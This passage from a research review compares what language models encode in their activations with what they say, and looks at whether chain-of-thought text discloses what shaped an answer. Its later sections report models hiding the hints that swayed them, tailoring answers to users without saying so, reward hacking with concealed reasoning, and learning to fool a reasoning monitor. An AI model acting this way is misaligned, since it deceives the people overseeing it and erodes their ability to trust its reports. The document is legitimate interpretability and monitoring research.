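When the reasoning models reasoned in writing, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge a model can state in the right context. That possibility applies to the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, because *Inside-Out* told the models to reply with only a name. Sok and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B reason before each of 16 attempts,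 and at least one attempt was correct for 59% of the questions it had first got wrong. Both experiments rely on the correct answer to identify the successful attempt, so they show that a model can reach a fact but not that a user would know which attempt to trust.

Models may also need to learn how to reason their way to a fact. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, but reinforcement learning can teach them to do better. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helped models reach some answers they otherwise could not, even for simple questions. They also found that models that invented facts while reasoning were more likely to answer incorrectly.

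## Judgments and errors that models encode but do not report

A model has to recall a musician's record label if it isn't in the prompt. Other questions are about the prompt itself, such as what kind of help a request calls for or whether an earlier step contains a mistake. Several studies from 2026 report that probes answer these questions far better than the models do when asked directly, but the probes often had advantages that the models lacked.

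### Sorting requests by what they need

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, sorted user requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change anything in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and it changes nothing. For the verbal baseline, a prompt defined the three distinctions, gave four labeled examples and asked the model for all three labels. The probes were linear classifiers, one per distinction, trained on 1,600 labeled requests. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

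On 920 new requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the model's own answers. Most of the difference came from judging whether a request needs outside information, where the probe scored 97.3% and the model 78.8%. They were almost equal at judging whether a request changes anything (99.2% and 98.0%). Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had overall gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points.

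Training explains much of this. Classifiers trained on the same 1,600 examples, but given only the wording of the requests, got all three labels right 83–86% of the time, beating Llama's answers by 15 to 18 points. The labels depend partly on the researchers' definition of outside information, which excludes facts the model has already learned unless they change over time. A classifier can learn this distinction more easily from 1,600 examples than a model can from a definition and four examples.

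The activations hold information beyond the wording of the requests. On 220 requests with misleading phrases, such as one that mentions a report titled "Current Stock" but already contains the number it asks for, the probes got all three labels right 60.5% of the time and the text classifiers 36–39%. But Choo and colleagues did not train the model on the 1,600 examples or compare the probes with the probabilities it gave to each label, so they have not shown that the information fails to reach the model's output.

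### Unequal clues and unequal questions

A probe can also outperform prompting because it uses a clue that the prompt removes. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of parallel. The rhetorical task was to rank passages from a Latin sermon by how closely they mirror a given passage, as "health might be wounded" mirrors "strength might be weakened". The narrative task was to rank short stories by whether they illustrate the same proverb as a given story. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every true parallel ranks above all other candidates and falls as true parallels move down the list.

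| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a 1B Llama model | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| The same model, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 8B Llama model, prompted | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance between passages | 0.98 | not tested |

The last row undermines the large rhetorical gap. Parallel passages in these sermons are usually close together, so ranking candidates by distance alone works better than the probe. The probe used activations from a pass over the whole sermon, and these may encode each passage's position. But the prompt listed 20 candidates in random order, so the model could not use distance when answering. Adding the activations to distance left the score at 0.98, so there is no evidence that the probe detected anything about rhetoric beyond what distance provides.

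The matching scores on narratives are no more informative. The prompted Llama models put fewer than half of the story pairs in the right order, no better than chance, and a probe with the same score had probably found little too. McGovern and colleagues did not score the candidates by token probability, so their results do not show whether those probabilities would have ranked the candidates better than the small models' written scores did.

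Goel and colleagues gave the probe and the model different tasks, using arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. The researchers replaced one of the earlier answers in the conversation with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to it or by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied. They then trained a linear probe to tell the corrupted conversations from the clean ones. Its AUC was above 0.98 in all five setups, on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stayed above 0.91 on types of error left out of training.

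This study does compare the probe with output probabilities. It tests six scores based on them, such as the model's average uncertainty about the next token, and the best reached an AUC of 0.694. But these scores measure how sure the model is of its continuation, and a model can continue confidently from a wrong number. In the verbal baseline, the model rated its confidence but was not asked whether an earlier step was wrong. A fairer comparison would ask the model that question and use the margin between YES and NO.

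Some of the probe's success may also come from the numbers in the text. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read the average of the starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, had an AUC of about 0.91.

The main probe could not predict whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests why a model's decisions and the correctness of its answers might differ as probe targets. A model's activations must encode its own decisions, such as whether to refuse, because they produce those decisions, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, since that also depends on the world.

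Accuracy also did not improve when Goel and colleagues had the models redo the corrupted step, although the probe's alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, so many of their wrong answers must have had other causes.

### When the model's answer beats the probe

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. One version learned by imitating recipes without these ingredients, and the other through reinforcement learning that rewarded leaving them out. Both versions avoided all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes, up from 4% before training.

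Agarwal then asked the models which ingredients they would avoid but a traditional chef would use. The untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients, the imitation-trained model 0.16 and the reward-trained model 0.07. The trained models had also become worse at describing other people's cooking. Asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, compared with 36% and 14% for the trained models. Training seems to have suppressed the words in every context, rather than given the models a rule that they follow but cannot state.

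To look for the missing information, Agarwal trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out:

| Prediction method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The more common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4 |
| Best linear probe | 81.6 |
| Best neural-network probe | 83.8 |
| The model's own list of what it would use | 87.8 |

The best probe gained only 6.4 points over each ingredient's own base rate, nearly all of them on soy sauce and sugar. Even that gain may come from recognizing dishes that wouldn't contain those ingredients anyway. The model's own list gained 10.4 points over the same base rates. The probe would have seemed impressive if compared with a single majority guess for all the ingredients together, which scores 65.0%.

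The comparison is uneven because writing a list of ingredients lets the model do part of the work of writing the recipe, whereas the probe reads an activation from before that work begins. The linear probe on the final layer scored 9 points below the base rate, which suggests it overfitted its 900 training dishes. The recipes used for probing also fit poorly with the trained ban, since only 19% of them omitted garlic. The result is therefore better evidence that a model can predict its own recipes than that it can report a rule it has learned.

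### Grammar by model size and language

The clearest evidence on the size of the gap comes from *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), which did not use probes. It extended Song and colleagues' English comparison to 101 languages and 121,305 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair has an agreement error, such as a singular verb with a plural subject. The "inarticulate gap" is the accuracy of a model's sentence probabilities minus the model's accuracy when asked to pick the correct sentence by replying 1 or 2.

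In the seven languages with the most text online, the gap for Gemma 3 base models, which have not had instruction tuning, narrowed from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, a gap of 0.473 means at most 52.7% of the smallest model's answers were correct, about the same as guessing. The model may simply not have followed the instruction. After instruction tuning, the gap was 0.228 at 1 billion parameters and 0.038 at 27 billion.

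Languages with little text online show a small gap for a different reason. In the 36 least-resourced languages, the gap in the tuned Gemma 3 models was 0.035 at the smallest size and 0.047 at the largest, 27B. The 27B model's sentence probabilities favored the correct sentence only 61.7% of the time, so the model encoded little knowledge that its answers could fail to report.

A gap can also close because the probabilities get worse. Gemma 4 31B has a gap of −0.062 across all the languages. Instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of its sentence probabilities from 85.6% to 76.1%, while the accuracy of its answers fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%. The largest gaps among the tuned models were 0.219 for Llama 3 8B and 0.198 for TinyAya, which has 3.35 billion parameters.

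Both measures use the model's output, so this gap says nothing about information that never gets past the activations.

### Moving the answer toward the probe

If a model's activations contain a better answer than it gives, changing them might bring that answer out. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same activations. A knowledge probe predicts the right option, and a prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activation $h$ that gives the prediction probe the knowledge probe's scores:

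$$h' = h + W_p\,(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}(z_k - z_p)$$

Here $W_p$ contains the prediction probe's weights, $z_p$ contains its scores for the options, and $z_k$ contains the knowledge probe's scores. If a single option has a prediction score of −1, a knowledge score of 2 and a weight vector with a squared length of 4, the method adds three-quarters of the weight vector to the activation. This raises the prediction score by 3, to 2. A fuller version can also amplify the knowledge scores.

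Applied to six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the method had these effects on accuracy:

| Benchmark | Original answer (%) | Knowledge probe (%) | Adjusted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| BBH-Algorithmic (step-by-step reasoning) | 45.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K (school math, as multiple choice) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

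On general knowledge tests, the probe scored about the same as Llama's answers, so it had almost no advantage to transfer. It was 0.2 points ahead on science and engineering questions and 0.6 points behind on social science.

The intervention shows that activations along these directions affect the model's choice. But the knowledge scores come from a probe trained on correct answers, so the improvement may partly reflect what the probe learned in training. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions, yet Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time. Giving that option a fixed bonus might produce some of the same improvement. Park and colleagues compare the model's option probabilities with the probe's but do not test a fixed bonus, so they cannot rule out a badly placed threshold for choosing "undetermined".

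The math results also show how little an early activation may contain. Qwen2.5 7B chose the right option for 47.8% of the GSM8K questions, and the knowledge probe reached 50.3%. When the model wrote free-form answers instead, 91.6% were right. Applying the adjustment during writing lowered this to 90.7%.

### What stronger baselines leave

The choice of output score can turn a large gap into a deficit. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, scored multiple-choice options with a mean-difference probe built from 50 labeled questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probe reached 80% accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 48% for the output baseline, the length-normalized likelihood of each option. But when Park and colleagues had the same model choose from labeled options, it was right 90.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.0% this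 way, compared with 59.0% for the probe. (Their questions had three options instead of four, which is too small a change to explain such differences.)

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the probes of Armstrong and colleagues reached 80–81% on these two models, well above the 57–59% the models scored when choosing from labeled options. But the signal seems specific to this benchmark. In three smaller models, a probe built from science questions improved on the likelihood baseline by only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, while one built from TruthfulQA questions improved on it by 38 to 45.

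A stricter test is whether activations improve error prediction when the classifier already has everything available outside them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) predicted errors on cybersecurity questions using a baseline that combined the prompt, the answer, its token probabilities and its agreement with other samples. Adding activations from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters raised the AUC by 0.002 and 0.004 when the models had to recall catalog identifiers, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. The gain of 0.060 fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response.

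Weaker comparisons leave the size of the gap uncertain. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model identified only 45.1% of the hazards in its text. The paper calls the difference a 53-point gap, but AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a detection rate is measured at a single threshold. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares the accuracy of a probe with that of the model's YES and NO probabilities. The comparison uses the right scores but keeps the model's own threshold, which was the main problem on Villuri and colleagues' logic questions.

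Measured against a model's direct choice, the gap remains large on misconceptions and stereotypes, where the likely answer is often wrong, but nearly disappears on ordinary knowledge tests. The gap also tends to shrink as models grow. On TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe led Qwen3 4B by 22 points and Qwen3 14B by 14. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that the advantage persists in models with up to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons in writing. Linear models trained on activations with a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics better than the models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The baseline was the number each model wrote, so the probabilities of the numbers it did not write might also yield better estimates.

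## Reasoning text that omits what shaped the answer

Most of the comparisons so far used short answers, which have little room for anything but a verdict. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, which has room to mention whatever influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reports what produced the answer. To test this, they plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it, or they compare when the model settles on its answer with when the answer appears in the text.

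### Planting a hint

The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their reasoning did not mention the added features.

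Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Young reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

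| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4 |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

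Some of the answers that switched without acknowledging the hint may have omitted nothing, because an unsure model can switch answers by chance. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the target option to first place, yet 186 answers switched to that option. If about 186 of the 650 answers in the table's first row switched by chance, the acknowledgment rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

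The rates also differ between reasoning traces and final answers. In a rougher keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A prompt that asks for one option doesn't require an explanation of where the answer came from, just as the question about legs didn't require the word "spider", though Young describes the difference as suppression.

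### What counts as an acknowledgment

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen's team found. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judges used different criteria. The choice of judge alone can change the rate considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion study, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced answers. Keyword rules found acknowledgments in 74.4%, the rules plus a panel of three language models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet in 69.7%.

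The disagreement was greatest for the professor hint, where the rules and panel together gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. The rules accept any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Many chains of thought apparently mention the professor but then present the answer as the model's own work, so a reader would not learn that the hint affected the answer.

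In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning text that states a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They asked models for a view on matters such as a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also included a cue to the user's leanings, given as a summary or as raw material such as emails, and placed in either the user's message or a tool result. They used only cases where the same model had taken no firm side without the cue.

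All 15 open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although the cue's wording was the same in both places. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation, since each of the 11 models given a separate reading test identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

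But some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence. The cues pointed to each side equally often, so a model that ignored the cue would match it about half the time. Matching rates were between 43% and 58%, and were lowest for raw material from tools. If coincidences made up more of the matches for that material, the measured differences are too large.

Leaving a hint out of the reasoning text is also only weak evidence that the rest of the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text can't list every cause of an answer, and it may leave out a minor one while correctly describing the steps that mattered.

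### When the model settles on an answer

A chain of thought can also omit that the model has already settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways. A probe read the activations up to the cut. A forced-answer prompt made the model choose an option immediately. A monitor, another language model, read the text and named the option the text had reached, or replied "N/A" if there was none.

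On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with average differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

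Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when it continues as if the answer were still undecided. But a reader may lose little on easy questions. Although the monitor's job was to report the text's conclusion, not to predict the answer, a reader who knew the subject could often predict the model's answer to an MMLU question without any reasoning text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid trained probes and use the model's own probabilities. At each token $t$ they compute

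$$m_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The quantity $m_t$ extends the logit margin to whole answer phrases. The model counts as committed from the first token where $m_t$ favors its eventual answer by at least 2 (a margin of 2 is a probability of about 88%), provided that the preference never flips afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the first token where a program can read the verdict from the text.

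In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote a five-line response that ended with a verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even. The verdict appeared after 43 tokens on average, with a lead of 17 tokens between the model committing to it and stating it. When the model compared two sums instead, the lead was 31 tokens. It got about 16% of these comparisons wrong, and it had usually committed to those wrong answers in advance too, so the measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. The lead may overstate what a reader misses, because someone who sees a total written out can work out the verdict before the model states it.

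### Settled answers, guesses and the next word

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of longer chains of thought. They kept only cases where the reasoning made the model much more confident. Its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Stopping the reasoning when a probe detected the boundary shortened the text by up to 55%, with little loss of accuracy.

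Much of the text after the boundary hedges or rechecks an answer that no longer changes. This checking isn't necessarily redundant, because researchers can locate the boundary only in hindsight. If a check had overturned the answer, the boundary would probably have come later, so the checks after it are mostly those that found nothing wrong. An early answer can therefore be a guess that later checks didn't overturn. The models did abandon some guesses. GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought averaged 688 tokens when they included a confident answer that it later dropped, compared with 306 when they went straight to the final answer.

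To test which text affects the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition math problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. When they changed half, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The comparison is uneven because the test of early numbers removed all the later text, while the test of later numbers left the early reasoning intact for the model to read. The later text can still affect the answer, which changed in 28% of runs when half the later numbers were wrong.

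A probe that seems to find an early decision may be detecting the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer, both from the activation just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate. On Qwen3.5-4B, the next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%, barely above chance (18.6%). Near the end of the reasoning, accuracy on the final answer was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer and 85.7% one token before.

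Han and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next name. The cause is unclear because the model, task and type of probe all differed, but the result fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that MMLU answers are available early. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that on arithmetic, the answer researchers elicited directly from the model usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of the reasoning. It recommends checking a probe against the model's own answer margins before calling an answer settled.

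Changing a model's answer by altering its activations would be stronger evidence of commitment than predicting the answer from them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) decodes yes-or-no answers at the last token before the reasoning starts and also steers them this way. When Zhang and colleagues tried steering, the margin shifted slightly but the final answer did not reliably change.

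### When the text carries the computation

A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard task. On Han and colleagues' puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it answered directly (17.8%) but got 51.1% right with written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat such text as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message to a reader.

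METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, applied this idea to the hint test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It pointed out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required a calculation or the solution to a brainteaser. The clues gave the answers to math problems that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which are much harder to guess than one of four options.

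METR examined 21,272 responses in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue. Only three plausibly failed both to show the steps and to mention the clue. This standard is relaxed because a response that shows the steps passes even if it gives a false source for them. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model passes despite attributing the multiplication to a dream before adding 7. Under a stricter standard that required mentioning the clue, the models were not reliable even on complex clues, so they usually wrote out the computation but did not always disclose where it came from.

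Even so, OpenAI's o3 detected 99.3% of the responses that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others, though it was given only the problem and the response, not the clue. Detection was about as good for the simplest clues. The problems were too hard for the models, which probably made detection easier, since a correct answer without a sound derivation suggests outside help. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the models it tested, such as Claude Opus 4, are from 2025 or earlier.

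### What the text adds for a reader

These results suggest judging reasoning text by how much it helps someone predict a model's behavior. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work this out formally. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the output, and $Y$ a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The uplift $\delta$ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads $X$ and $Z$, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only $X$. They prove that

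$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

Here $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the information that the reasoning adds about $Y$ for someone who already has the prompt, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats about cheating, it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Because uplift measures how useful the reasoning is rather than how candid it is, uplift is zero when the prompt alone determines whether the model will cheat, even if the reasoning describes the cheating openly.

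Reasoning that shapes the output is not always useful either, because

$$I(Y;Z \mid X) = I(O;Z \mid X) - I(O;Z \mid X,Y)$$

If the reasoning determines only the names of a program's variables, it carries information about the output, but the last term subtracts all of it, leaving nothing that would help anyone detect cheating. The argument from hard tasks therefore shows only that a model that needs its chain of thought to solve a problem must put information about the output there, which may not include the information a monitor needs.

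Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap and elicitation error. An information gap occurs when a monitor misreads how the reasoning leads to the output. Elicitation error occurs when a monitor misjudges the property even when it knows the output. A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, but it can still misjudge the property.

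In this framework, an ideal reader who sees the prompt and output gains nothing from the reasoning, because the prompt and output already contain all the available information about $Y$. A limited reader can still gain if the reasoning makes the property easier to detect, which is the distinction between mutual and usable information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The benefit was small in the tests by Gema and colleagues. Adding the reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Luna's AUC for detecting tailored answers by 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, but produced no detectable increase when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition.

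The proofs cover properties of the output, such as cheating. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to questions about the process, such as whether a hint caused an answer.

### Training models to disclose more

Training that rewards only good results does not reliably make models disclose what influenced them. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, such training modestly increased how often models acknowledged hints, but the gains then leveled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

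*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with prompt optimization as ways of teaching a model reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Models trained with reinforcement learning did not consistently mention the exploit in their reasoning, and when they did, it was usually only in passing. The optimized prompts that produced frequent hacking often described the exploit in detail. Prompt optimization can pass on a strategy only through the prompt's text, whereas reinforcement learning can store it in the weights.

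Asking for disclosure has mixed effects. Gema and colleagues told models to attribute relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference between tool and user cues in 7 of 15 models. In four of those seven, the difference narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring to user cues rose. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the difference.

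Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded reasoning that makes the output predictable. For each prompt $x$, the model writes 16 chains of thought, and an output $o$ with reasoning $z$ earns a reward based on

$$\log P(o \mid z, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} P(o \mid z_k, x)$$

If an output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average across all 16, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the reasoning would fit any output equally well, the difference is zero.

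The team trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on tasks with loopholes, such as a math task that accepted any negative number as correct. When only the task was rewarded, the reasoning on two of the three tasks came to look genuine while the output used the loophole. An added reward for satisfying a monitor made the concealment worse. The information reward kept the monitor accurate on coding and math, though less cleanly on the task of translating mathematics into the formal language Lean. It also raised the score for coverage, a judge's rating from 0 to 4 of how completely the reasoning explains the answer:

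| Training reward | Coding | Math | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Reasoning text can score high on coverage without disclosing what shaped the answer. On the math task, training with the monitor reward raised coverage to 3.27, but the model also learned to fool the monitor, probably because a detailed derivation looks complete even when the answer comes from the loophole.

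Models might also learn to repeat the answer in the reasoning to earn the information reward. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B during training that the evaluator valued reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55.1% of its chains of thought contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt. A judge classified only about 1% as deliberate gaming.

*CRoS* (2026) tests more directly whether training makes models mention what influenced their answers. It uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, so a switch to that answer should rarely be due to chance. Its training method, which adds a "causality reward" based on scrambled chains of thought, improved accuracy and faithfulness.

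## Which internal content can be put into words

A model may be able to state information that it left out of its text if someone asks. It may also use information in a form it cannot report. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which parts of an activation could influence the model's later words as well as the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that traced "spider" through Claude, introduced a method for this in July 2026.

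### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$, which produces a score for every token, only to the vector from its last layer. The logit lens applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network, where later layers change little. Earlier layers represent concepts in different directions from the last layer, and the top-scoring tokens are often meaningless fragments.

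The Jacobian lens estimates what the remaining layers do on average. If researchers change one number in an activation very slightly, the final-layer vectors also change slightly, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. The researchers computed it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and averaged the results for each layer $\ell$:

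$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

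Averaging across prompts separates what the model could say from what it is about to say. Suppose researchers strengthen the direction for "France" in three prompts. This raises the score of "Paris" by 0.9 in a prompt about capitals, "euro" by 0.9 in one about currencies, and "French" by 0.9 in one about languages. It also raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in all three. "France" doesn't get the largest increase in any prompt, but it has the highest average increase, at 0.5 compared with 0.3 for each of the other words.

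Including later positions also matters. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" immediately, although that is unlikely to be the next word. Versions of the lens that ignore later positions are only slightly better than the logit lens.

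An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, which encourages the lens to skip the middle steps. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then answer "red", the tuned lens returned "red" from about 38% of the way through the network onward. The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known middle steps, and the Jacobian lens found those steps best in every set.

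### The size of the J-space

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some combination of these directions could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of only a few token directions, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the vector in this set closest to it.

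In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a typical activation contained about 25 token directions at above-chance levels. Together they explained less than 10% of the variation in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. The lens's readouts became meaningful about 38% of the way through the layers. Earlier layers may contain nothing the model could verbalize, or the lens may fail to read them. After about 92%, the readouts mostly matched the next token.

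A single idea, such as "animals", can account for dozens of directions, so 25 directions do not amount to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already seen appeared in the readouts at any one time, and only one or two in a single layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet.

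### What a swap changes

To test whether these directions affect what a model says, the researchers exchange two of them. Let the matrix $V$ hold the directions for the old and new concepts, and let $c = V^\dagger h$ be the activation's weights on them ($V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds those weights). If $\sigma$ exchanges the two weights, the new activation is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

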